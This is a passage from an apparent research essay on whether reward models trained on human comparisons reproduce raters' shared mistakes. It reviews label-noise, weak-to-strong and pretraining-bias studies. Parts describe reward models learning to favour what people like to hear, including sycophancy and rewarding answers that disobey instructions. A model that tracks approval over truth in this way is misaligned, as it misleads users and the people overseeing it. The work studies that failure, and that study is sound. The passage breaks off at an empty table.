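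These results leave open whether a reward model can correct its raters, though they are sometimes read as proof that it can't. Lang and colleagues say that no algorithm can select the true reward function "without further assumptions or inductive biases". Inductive biases are built-in tendencies to prefer some functions over others, and a network that starts as a pretrained language model has plenty of them. The theorems do imply that if a reward model corrects a mistake its raters consistently make, the correction has to come from something besides their labels. The obvious candidate is the concepts the base model already has.

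### How well the premises hold

The premise that labels record judgments is true when raters supply the labels, but not when a unit test or proof checker does. Even when it is true, it doesn't establish that a reward model can learn only approval, because approval is evidence of quality.

The calculation behind the second premise is correct, but it applies only to networks trained on the raters' picks. If a language model grades answers against a checklist without such training, there is no reason to expect it to be near this minimum, and its mistakes have other causes.

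Raters err predictably. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* gives a verbal example: most people asked how much society should spend to save one child from leukaemia will say there is no limit, an answer nobody could act on.

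But the argument needs cases where most raters prefer the worse answer, and an overlooked flaw alone only splits them evenly. To win a majority, the worse answer must also appeal to raters in some other way, such as through a more confident tone or a simpler story. The earlier finding that people missed over half the critical errors in model-written summaries therefore shows that raters often overlook serious flaws, but not how often they prefer the worse summary. Cases where most raters prefer the worse answer surely exist, but how much of a typical dataset they make up is much less certain.

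The fourth premise is the weakest. The derivation finds the minimum loss for a dataset with unlimited picks for every pair. In a real dataset, most answers appear in only one comparison, and for a pair with one recorded pick, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. The function with the lowest loss on the actual data would memorise every pick, including accidental clicks. Developers stop training well before that, and the function the network learns depends on its starting weights and how training changed them. Many functions fit the same picks about equally well but give different scores to answers that nobody rated.

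Alex Turner, a researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, makes a general version of this objection to Yudkowsky's list. He thinks people treat a loss function as a goal that the trained system comes to share, when it is only a source of small adjustments to the network. In *Four usages of loss in AI*, he separates the idealised loss, which people prove theorems about, from the sequence of computations that changes the weights. A theorem about the minimum of the idealised loss doesn't establish what kind of network those changes produce.

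Turner mainly objects to the idea that agents come to want reward. The approval argument doesn't require a reward model to want anything, because training corrects the model's output directly on each comparison. His objection therefore has limited force for answers much like those in the data. It matters more for unfamiliar answers, where training hasn't corrected the output. In his dialogue with Wentworth, Tyre raises the similar possibility that simple ideas an agent learns early, before it has any detailed model of its raters, might persist. A reward model could likewise learn "correct answers win" from its many easy comparisons and never fully learn the exceptions.

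Suppose 2% of comparisons pit a confident wrong answer against a correct one, and 65% of raters pick the wrong one. A reward model that scores the correct answer 0.62 higher in these pairs would have an average loss only about 0.004 above that of a model that matches the raters' preferences. With a total loss of perhaps 0.5 or 0.6, the difference would be hard to notice. But in a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, 2% is 800, and raters would pick the wrong answer in about 520 of them and the correct one in about 280. That is overwhelming evidence that raters favor confident wrong answers, if the network treats the 800 comparisons as cases of the same thing.

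If the raters' errors are 400 unrelated misconceptions with two comparisons each, the reward model can learn very little about any of them from the labels. The argument is therefore most convincing for mistakes that a simple rule describes, like trusting a confident tone. This fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on "compactly describable" errors. The argument is less convincing for scattered errors of fact, because a network that had learned a general preference for correct answers could keep it with almost no increase in training loss.

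Defenders of the argument can reply that more data and more capable networks bring reward models closer to the ideal minimum of the loss. With ten times the comparisons, a misconception that appeared twice would appear about twenty times, and a more capable network is better at recognising what the cases have in common. In a comment on *Four usages of loss in AI*, someone speaking for the Alignment Research Center defends the underlying assumption, arguing that selecting for low loss across a broad range of situations gives at least an initial reason to expect low loss in others. The commenter predicts what GPT-3, an early large language model, will write by asking what the best prediction would be for a system with its knowledge and abilities. This generally works, the commenter finds, though far from perfectly. By the same method, one should expect a strong reward model to give its best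 prediction of the raters' picks, and a network trained on internet text has learned a lot about what fools people.

That is a reasonable default, and it makes the argument harder to dismiss as networks improve. But the commenter calls it only a best guess, and it is least secure for the answers that matter most, which are the kinds no rater has seen. More comparisons bring a reward model closer to the raters' verdicts on the kinds of answer they have compared. They do much less to settle its scores for new kinds, which a policy keeps producing during training. Developers can collect fresh ratings of those answers, which makes the scores less arbitrary but also gives the network a chance to learn any mistakes raters make about them.

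## Learning from flawed labels: when a model outdoes its raters

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one on questions of 100 types, all equally common. On 80 types, each rater picks the correct answer 70% of the time. On the other 20 the wrong answer is more appealing, and each rater picks it 70% of the time. The chance that a single label is right is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

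A reward model that always predicts the majority's choice ranks the correct answer higher on the 80 ordinary types and lower on the other 20, so it is 80% accurate. This is 18 percentage points more accurate than each of its raters, but the model still makes every mistake that most of them make. It removes only the random part of their errors, as asking more people would. A majority vote of three raters is right 67% of the time, and larger panels approach 80% but never pass it.

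A reward model that tracked quality would be right on all 100 types. But it would match only 62% of fresh labels from the same raters, while the majority predictor would match 70%, so a developer who compared the two on held-out labels would choose the worse one.

Only accuracy on the 20 blind-spot types can show whether a reward model tracks more than rater approval, but most experiments on flawed labels report a single average over all cases.

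### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) is the standard demonstration that neural networks can cope with bad labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues took correctly labelled pictures of handwritten digits and, for each one, added up to 100 examples with randomly chosen labels. At 100 to 1, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, because about ten of the random labels are right by chance. A small convolutional network trained on this mixture still identified 91% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

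This works because random labels push the network's weights in many directions, and those pushes roughly cancel out, leaving a small consistent push from the correct labels. Training takes more data as the share of random labels grows. With ten random labels per correct one, the digit network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed about 10,000.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove a matching result in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With unlimited data, errors spread evenly over K classes do no harm if fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For ten digits the limit is 90%, just above the roughly 89% of labels that were wrong in the 100-to-1 experiment.

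A comparison of two answers has K = 2, which lowers the limit to 50%. With ten digits, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones eight to one and the correct digit can still be the most common label, because the errors are split among the nine other digits. With two answers, every error favors the same wrong answer, so a reward model has much less room for labeling errors than the digit results suggest.

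Rolnick and colleagues also tested unevenly spread errors. With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, they skewed the wrong labels towards particular digits, such as the one a network most often confused with the true digit. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as common as the correct one.

### Whether this answers the argument

Turner cited these results against Yudkowsky's claim that the best predictor of human ratings will reproduce the raters' predictable errors. Wentworth replied that the results fit the claim. In the skewed experiment, the correct label was always at least as common as any other. Wentworth noted that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when the leading wrong label became as common as the correct one, and he expected accuracy close to zero if the wrong label became more common than the correct one.

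His explanation is that the network learns how often each label occurs, and the experimenters count only its top guess. If 20% of the 1s are labeled 7, the network, when shown a 1, gives 7 a probability of about 20%, and its top guess is still 1.

Turner objected that Yudkowsky's claim was about errors with a compact description, such as "many 1s are labelled 7". He thought the claim therefore predicted clearly more mistakes as such labels multiplied, and that didn't happen. Another reply in the thread pointed to a problem with Wentworth's account. In some of the experiments, accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, even though the correct label was always the most common. A network that had learned the label frequencies should have lost almost no accuracy. Someone suggested that these networks had too little data to learn the frequencies well, which would fit the finding that noisier datasets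 need more correct labels.

Wentworth seems right that the experiment covers errors found in a minority of labels, like those on the 80 ordinary types. It provides almost no evidence about the other 20. He didn't think the result should change anyone's mind much in either direction.

As Turner points out, predictable errors can be harmless if they stay in the minority, but this applies less well to reward models, which output a graded score instead of a top guess. The correct answer's ideal lead is 2.2 if 10% of raters pick the wrong answer but only 0.4 if 40% do, and a modest bonus for length or confident tone could reverse a lead that small.

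### Corrupted preferences and human mistakes

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Beyond Binary Preferences* by corrupting the training data of an actual reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the HelpSteer2 labels, which grade each comparison on seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced a growing share of the grades with random ones and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

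| Share of labels replaced at random | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

The model holds up well even when random grades replace three-quarters of the labels, but most of the labels still favour the originally preferred answer. A random grade favours each answer three times in seven and neither one time in seven, so with 75% of labels replaced, about 57% of all labels still point the original way and 32% point the opposite way. The original preference remains more common than its opposite until every label is random, at which point the model learns essentially nothing.

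Afsharrad and colleagues report a second kind of corruption, which they call systematic shift noise, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when it affected every label. The name suggests a shared bias, but the procedure moves each grade one level up or down with equal probability. A slight preference can become a tie or a moderate preference, but it can't become a preference for the other answer. This is therefore evidence about careless grading, and it doesn't bear on mistakes that most raters make in the same direction. (These models also used a loss designed for graded labels instead of the usual Bradley–Terry loss.)

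Human errors are harder for a model to overcome. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, used tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech. Crowd workers had later labelled the same words, so the researchers replaced up to 20% of the expert labels with mistakes the workers had made. For comparison, they corrupted the same share of labels with artificial noise.

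Accuracy on clean test data stayed high with artificial noise but fell steadily as human errors increased. With the more realistic kinds of human error, accuracy appeared to rise when the test data contained the same errors, so a developer with only crowd labels would have seen improvement while the model got worse. Chong and colleagues attribute the difference to human errors depending on the text, which means a model can learn to reproduce them. The trained models also gave many of the human errors as high a probability as correct labels, but gave artificial errors a lower one.

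The crowd's majority label disagreed with the experts on 20.46% of the data, so the proportion of blind spots in the opening example is plausible. But part-of-speech tagging has conventions that an untrained person wouldn't know, and raters comparing chatbot answers may do better or worse.

### A small model in the rater's place

The experiments so far corrupted labels artificially or used labels containing a crowd's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead used a weak language model as the rater. They wanted to know what will happen when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can study a version of that problem now by having a small model supervise a large one.

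The procedure has three steps. The researchers fine-tune a small model on true labels and have it label new examples. They then fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well it could have done. The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

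In weak-to-strong generalisation, a student model becomes more accurate than the supervisor that labelled its training data. This may seem surprising because training rewarded the student only for matching the supervisor's labels. A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the supervisor's labels worked as well as true ones.

The majority predictor in the opening example would have a PGR of (80 − 62)/(100 − 62), or 47%, even though it copies every shared mistake. A PGR means something slightly different in these experiments, where a small model supplies the labels. People sometimes click the wrong button, but the small model's labels are a fixed function of the text, so a student with unlimited data could learn to reproduce all of the small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that the PGR should then be zero. A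 positive PGR shows that the student failed to learn some mistakes it could in principle have predicted.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language benchmarks, PGR was often above 50% for the largest students and exceeded 20% even with the weakest supervisors. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from nearly zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size.

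The third task was to train a reward model on the preference data used for ChatGPT. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Burns and colleagues list the difference from the language tasks as an open question. Because the "true" labels were also human preferences, the result measures how well a large model recovers human approval from a small model's imitation of it. Even a PGR of 100% would not have shown that a reward model can correct people.

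The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that was always correct would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was correct, but the real students often agreed noticeably more. On the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the data. It had not seen any example twice, so it was learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires true labels.

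Larger student models copied fewer of their raters' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. This is the paper's best evidence against the idea that stronger models simply match their raters' judgments more closely. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

They also tested an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer mistakes. Reward modelling improved instead when they first fine-tuned the student on the text of the answers, without any preferences, which added 10 to 20 points. Combining that with ideal stopping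 gave a PGR of 30–40%.

### The same error rate with different errors

An appendix to the same paper reports an experiment in which the number of errors stays the same but different examples are mislabeled. This experiment is more relevant to the dispute about reward models than the headline results are.

In the simplest version, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal features for a set of science questions, without fine-tuning whole networks. The weak supervisors used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisors, and it agreed with their labels far more often than those labels were correct.

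The researchers then made new labels by flipping true ones at random until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. A student trained on the new labels was much more accurate than they were.

In a third version, the researchers combined the two by randomly flipping some of the labels from the supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. It removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the majority predictor does in the opening example.

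Next they fine-tuned full models on several sets of labels with equal error rates. The wrong labels were on the longest prompts in one set and on the shortest in another. Other sets had random errors, errors where a well-trained strong model was least confident, or errors where it was most confidently correct. The students' accuracy varied widely between sets. When the errors followed an easy rule, such as "wrong on the longest prompts", students learned them much faster than they learned a small model's natural errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

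In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt giving the weak supervisor's label. The student could then match the supervisor's labels by reading that sentence and ignoring the question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the unmodified tasks to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

Real answers don't include their own ratings, but a confident tone can predict the rating almost as well if raters are reliably misled by it. Results for a small model's scattered errors are a poor guide to how a reward model will handle a consistent mistake like that.

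### How much of the error is copied

Turner had also cited the weak-to-strong results, and Wentworth answered with a rough estimate based on the paper's graphs. On the language tasks, he put the weak supervisor's accuracy at about 60%. When the supervisor was right, the student agreed about 90% of the time, so it made errors of its own in 6% of all cases (10% of 60%). When the supervisor was wrong, he took 70% as a middling figure for how often the student agreed, which adds another 28% (70% of 40%). The student was wrong in about 34% of all cases, and 28 of those 34 percentage points were mistakes it shared with its supervisor. Wentworth concluded that copying the supervisor's mistakes was already the main obstacle to better performance.

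Another commenter objected that a student can share its supervisor's mistakes without having copied them. Some questions are hard for every model, and two models trained separately on true labels would get many of the same ones wrong. When student and supervisor are about the same size, they make very similar predictions whatever labels the student learns from.

The objection is correct, so 28 points is an upper limit on the error due to copying. Suppose a strong model trained on true labels would still miss 30% of the questions the supervisor got wrong. Those misses would account for 12 of the 28 points, leaving 16 due to the weak labels. Copying would still be the largest single source of error, but by a much smaller margin. The true figure depends on how the strong model does on those questions when trained on true labels, which the graph Wentworth used doesn't show.

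Turner answered that larger students agree less with the supervisor's mistakes. That could be because they learn to ignore the mistakes, or equally because they are better at the task and so make fewer mistakes of their own. Wentworth's critic favoured the second explanation. The appendix is stronger evidence on copying than this graph under either explanation, because it changes the errors while keeping the error rate the same.

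### Weak-to-strong reward models since 2025

Later experiments confirm that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its student will do. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on three question-answering tasks. GPT-2's accuracy was about 65% on two tasks and 67% on the third, and the PGRs were 46%, 4% and 21%. The confidence term that had worked well for Burns and colleagues raised the PGR on two tasks but left the student less accurate than GPT-2 on the third.

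Their own method trains the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. When it probably can, the method trains it on its own answer instead of the weak label. This raised the three PGRs to 65%, 15% and 35%. The predictor needs true labels from other tasks, so the improvement doesn't come from the weak supervision alone.

A policy in training keeps producing answers unlike those in the dataset, so it also matters whether a reward model improves on its supervisor on unfamiliar data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on one preference dataset, used them to label more of that dataset, trained 8-billion-parameter students on those labels, and tested the students on other datasets. The three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets they used all differed in their prompts, answers and rating instructions.

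On the dataset they were trained on, Llama students beat their supervisors in all six cases, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Qwen students did so in only three of six. PGR is unreliable here because some supervisors already nearly matched the ceiling. In one case, a gain of 0.82 points produced a PGR of around 1,000%.

Gains on one dataset didn't reliably predict gains on others. For example, a Llama student trained on UltraFeedback beat its supervisor by 5.8 points on one new dataset and by 0.6 on another. Le and colleagues emphasise this fragility, and they are right that accuracy on familiar data can make a reward model look better than it is. Still, their table shows ordinary students beating their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests on new datasets, though sometimes only slightly.

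They also found that ordinary students fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling on new datasets, but that weak supervision accounted for only about 1.2 of those points. The rest remained when students learned from the dataset's original labels. Part of it presumably reflects real differences between groups of raters, since a model that had learned one group's approval perfectly would still mispredict another's. A reward model's failure on unfamiliar data is therefore poor evidence that it has copied its raters' mistakes.

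Le and colleagues improved the results by penalising the student during fine-tuning for drift from its original internal representations. For a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, this raised the advantage over its supervisor from 1.7 to 3.6 points on familiar data and from 1.5 to 8.2 on one new dataset. But a Qwen student trained the same way finished 2.6 points below its supervisor on that new dataset. The labels in all these tests were again raters' judgments, so the study measures how well approval transfers between datasets and does not address blind spots.

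### Why a student departs from its labels

Theorists have proposed several reasons why a student might not learn its supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common ones: the student has more capacity than the supervisor, its training includes stronger regularisation (a penalty or constraint that keeps the student from fitting the labels too closely), or training stops before the student has learned the mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which the student improves because it cannot fit the mistakes, and reports that the gain correlates with how badly the student fits its labels.

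Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this into a limit on how much a student can gain:

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C × √(disagreement between them)

Here C is a constant, and both error and disagreement are measured as differences between predicted probabilities. Training on weak labels works by reducing the disagreement, and as the disagreement approaches zero, so does the possible gain. Disagreement makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a matching upper bound allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by the same amount.

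Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study reward learning in small two-layer networks that they can analyse exactly. Their strong model starts with roughly the right features for judging answers on a task, and it learns from the supervisor's labels how to combine them. They prove that it can find the right combination from relatively few examples. But the guarantee only holds down to the supervisor's own error, so on this task the strong model gets as close to the right combination as its supervisor did, but no closer. The theorem explains how weak labels can quickly point a strong model at the intended task, but it offers less support for the idea that the model will then correct the labels.

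### When a network copies its raters' errors

We can extend the opening example to include the amount of data. Suppose that a network can already recognise correct answers, is trained to predict the raters, and initially predicts that they favour correct answers on four out of five types of question. The odds that any one type is a blind spot, where raters favour the wrong answer, then start at 1 to 4. Each wrong pick by a rater multiplies those odds by 7/3, and each correct pick divides them by 7/3. The network ranks the wrong answer higher once the odds pass 1, which takes two more wrong picks than correct ones.

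If it treats the 100 types as unrelated, the results are:

| Comparisons per type | Share of blind spots copied | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 53% | 87% |
| 25 | 96% | 80% |

With one comparison per type, the network is right every time, even though only 62% of the labels are accurate. As the same raters provide more labels, the network's accuracy falls to 80%, the same as that of a perfect predictor of the raters' majority judgment.

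Now suppose that the 20 blind spots share a feature, such as a wrong answer written in a confident tone, and that the network treats them as one kind of question. One comparison of each type then gives it 20 comparisons of that kind. If it starts with the same odds of 1 to 4 for the whole group, it has a 95% chance of copying the raters' mistakes on all 20 types. It copied none in the first row of the table, where the labels and error rate were the same.

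The example fits the experiments well, although real networks don't reason this way and it makes a large assumption that they can recognise correct answers. Students copied the errors on long prompts quickly, copied a small model's natural errors more slowly, and often improved throughout training when the errors were random. The example also helps explain why a student's accuracy can rise and then fall. The student learns the task from most of the examples before it has seen enough of the exceptions to learn them too. One commenter on Turner and Wentworth's exchange expected that stopping training at the right time could keep accuracy from falling as networks grow, but that accuracy would level off because training would have to stop so early.

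Whether an error is predictable depends on both the error and the network. A small model's mistakes can be hard for a large model to predict, because the large model's earlier training included nothing about small models. But Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A reward model that starts from a language model may need very few comparisons to recognise a mistake that its raters share with millions of other people.

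## What the reward model takes from its pretrained base

A base model that recognises popular mistakes may also represent them as mistakes, and the main reply to the approval argument builds on this. Predicting a large part of the internet takes some grasp of which claims are true, which programs work and what counts as helping someone, so the network presumably has these concepts before it sees any comparisons. Preference training is brief compared with pretraining, so it may connect the score to a concept the network already has more readily than it builds a model of the raters from scratch. If "correct" or "helpful" fits the many easy comparisons, the score might track that concept even where the raters are wrong.

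The counter-reply is that the network also learns the concept of "what people like" in pretraining, since the same text includes product reviews, vote counts, flattery, and articles debunking common beliefs. So it doesn't have to build a model of the raters from scratch either.

This weakens one of the better objections to the approval argument, that scattered misconceptions with only a comparison or two each are too sparse for a reward model to learn. A concept of popular opinion covers all of them, so their comparisons add up as evidence for it. In the earlier example of 100 question types, 70% of picks go to the wrong answer on 20 blind spots. Suppose the score could follow either correctness or popular opinion, and that popular opinion matches the raters' majority on every type. The two concepts then disagree only on the blind spots, where one comparison of each type typically gives 14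 wrong picks and 6 correct ones. By the same arithmetic as before, the eight extra wrong picks multiply the odds in favour of popular opinion by (7/3)^8, or about 880. A network that initially favoured correctness by 100 to 1 would switch to popular opinion after these 100 comparisons.

Real networks don't weigh hypotheses like this, but the example shows that having the right concept in the base isn't enough. For the reply to work, popular opinion must also be harder for training to reach, or a poor match for these particular raters. It might well be a poor match, because a tired person working through long answers for pay may make mistakes that internet text rarely describes.

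### Love and freedom

Both sides assume that something from the base survives preference training and shapes the score. Christian and colleagues found a sign of this in 2025, when they scored every token as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, starting from different bases. The model that started from Gemma, Google's open model, scored versions of "love" highest, while the one that started from Meta's Llama ranked "freedom" first.

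Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, checked whether this was a fluke. They gave 54 versions of the question, half of them about the *worst* thing ever, to ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They sorted the answers with a psychology dictionary that separates words of agency, which concern individual goals ("success", "capability"), from words of communion, which concern relationships ("friends", "love").

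Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models scored words for the worst thing ever. The difference is moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. It is also relative, since the ten top-scoring tokens of a Llama-based model still included more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33). Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

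The same split appears in the probabilities that the language models themselves give to these words, both in the chat versions that developers usually start from and in the raw pretrained ones. Christian and colleagues also compared the two families directly by treating the difference between two language models as a reward:

implicit reward of a word = log(probability under Llama) − log(probability under Gemma)

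This works because the objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact solution, in which the policy's log-probabilities differ from the starting model's in proportion to the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. Any language model can therefore be described as the result of training another on some reward. Christian and colleagues weighted the difference by how likely the word was, to exclude junk tokens that neither model would produce. "Freedom" then scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

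To rule out differences in training, they trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then held steady without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models trained from a third base, Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and still differed from the other two at the largest amount of data tried.

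Two reward models from another developer, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still showed a wide gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. This suggests that the base's influence is durable, but the developer's method may have contributed. It includes a term that preserves the base's ability to write text, which may also preserve the base's preferences. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this, and nobody has separated the method's effect from the data's.

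Two networks trained on the same labels, with the same loss and settings, gave different scores, so the scores reflect something besides the raters' approval. This is evidence against the premise that training brings a network close to the function with the lowest loss, at least with the amounts of data used to train many open reward models.

But the scores here don't track quality. The Llama-based models prefer "freedom" and the Gemma-based models prefer "love", and most people would say that neither answer is better. One-word answers to questions like this are also presumably rare in preference data, so the labels hardly constrain their scores and the base can affect them most. Training on more comparisons narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, as the approval argument predicts. The experiment shows that the base affects scores where rater judgments leave them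 open, but not that it overrides those judgments on answers raters have seen.

### Family resemblance and mathematical skill

Reward models also favor writing from their own base model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, then converted the scores to ranks. Reward models ranked answers from their own base, or from close relatives of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant, and it held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. This bias tracks neither rater approval nor quality, and it could matter in practice because developers often train a policy from the same family as the reward model.

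Some of what carries over from the base is more useful. In the mathematics part of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combination of two preference datasets and changed only the base. The best model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 71.6%, against 61.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 69.9% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They connect this to Qwen's own strength in mathematics. Since the labels were the same, the extra knowledge that affected how the reward model scored answers must have come from the base.

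Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers used only one of the two datasets, with the small Qwen and Llama models scoring 64.5% and 63.9%. Raters also usually prefer a correct solution when they can recognise one, so a network that knows more mathematics is better at predicting approval too. The result supports the claim that scores are sensitive to quality, using knowledge the labels didn't supply, but it provides little evidence about raters' blind spots.

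### Labels that a reward model doesn't follow

A stronger sign of inherited concepts would be a reward model disagreeing with labels it had trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) looked for this in a small reward model (435 million parameters) whose training data included 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of these comparisons, the trained model still gave a higher score to the answer the human had rejected. In 8%, it had agreed with the human before it trained on this dataset and disagreed afterwards.

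Revel and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo judge each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-4 Turbo favoured one answer, it agreed with the human in 86% of the comparisons that the reward model had ranked as the human did all along, but in only 34% of those that the reward model had ranked the opposite way all along. The two models were trained independently, and Revel and colleagues suggest that they share an understanding of these features that sometimes differs from the human labels. This is roughly what we would expect if the reply to the approval argument is right.

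A reward model that tracked only approval could produce nearly the same figures. If two raters agree on two-thirds of comparisons, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice will contradict between 21% and 33% of individual labels, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. A resistance rate of 26% falls inside that range. GPT-4 Turbo would also tend to agree with such a predictor over a careless label, because most people would.

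Revel and colleagues attribute part of the resistance to noisy data. GPT-4 Turbo was indifferent between the answers in 73% of comparisons, and when the researchers read some of the data, they often couldn't tell the answers apart either. To show that the reward model was correcting its raters, researchers would have to show the disputed comparisons to a new panel of similar raters and find that most still preferred the answer the model scored lower.

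### Which concept the score attaches to

If the reply is right, the score should tend to follow the concept developers had in mind when several concepts fit the training labels. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early, broad test of this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. For each of 69 distribution shifts, they trained a reward model on one kind of task and tested it on another. The datasets pair clearly good answers with clearly bad ones, so there are few rater mistakes to copy, and errors on the new task mostly reflect which concept the model learned.

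A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to judge answers about Python programming picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. Training on easy pattern puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. At first, these results seemed to strongly support the reply, because they suggested that the reward model had learned a general concept of following instructions.

Other shifts pitted following instructions against related concepts. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that the responder would earn $100 for answering in capitals. Reward models often scored the capitalized answer higher. They also gave higher scores to accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and their scores reflected common human misconceptions and reasoning errors. Clymer and colleagues conclude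 that the scores tracked something like a persona from internet text.

Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, was the best single description of the reward model's choices. Across the test tasks, the reward model picked the better answer, as it was trained to do, 66% of the time on average, but it picked the answer that was more likely under its pretrained base 70% of the time. This preference for likely text is odd, because the layer that produces the score starts out random and has no such preference built in.

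The results give little support to the idea that the model learned low perplexity as a surface cue because good answers in the training data were also less surprising. If it had, its mistakes should have matched perplexity most closely where the cue had worked best in training, but this relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues tentatively suggest instead that training more easily finds concepts that appear often in pretraining text, such as an agreeable persona, though they describe their evidence as weak. If they are right, there is no particular reason to expect training to find the concept of truth more easily than the concept of popularity.

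LLaMA-30B is an old model, and its successors may do better. Size alone didn't help much between 3 and 30 billion parameters, the range tested. Larger models transferred better between subjects, but on average they did no better on the shifts designed to separate related concepts, and their mistakes coincided with perplexity more often.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found a similar problem when it stress-tested methods that draw a concept out of a language model with no labels, or with labels for easy cases only. On a set of political claims, the methods were supposed to label factual correctness, but the labels from all but one matched the claims' political leaning better. On online comments, most methods that were supposed to find sexually explicit text matched toxicity labels about as well or better. The paper proposes that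 sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is another prominent feature like political leaning and toxicity. If that is also true in reward models, "what this person would like to hear" may be among the first concepts a reward model learns from preference training.

### Labels a model makes for itself

The most direct evidence that base models have useful concepts ready comes from experiments that remove the raters. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, in which a base model labels a dataset itself and then trains on those labels. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

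α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards labels that all express one concept the model understands. The second rules out sets in which, for example, A is better than B and B is better than A. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step the model labels one more example in light of the others, the algorithm repairs any contradictions, and it keeps the new label if the total improves. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a label that makes the total worse, so that a bad start doesn't trap it.

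| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
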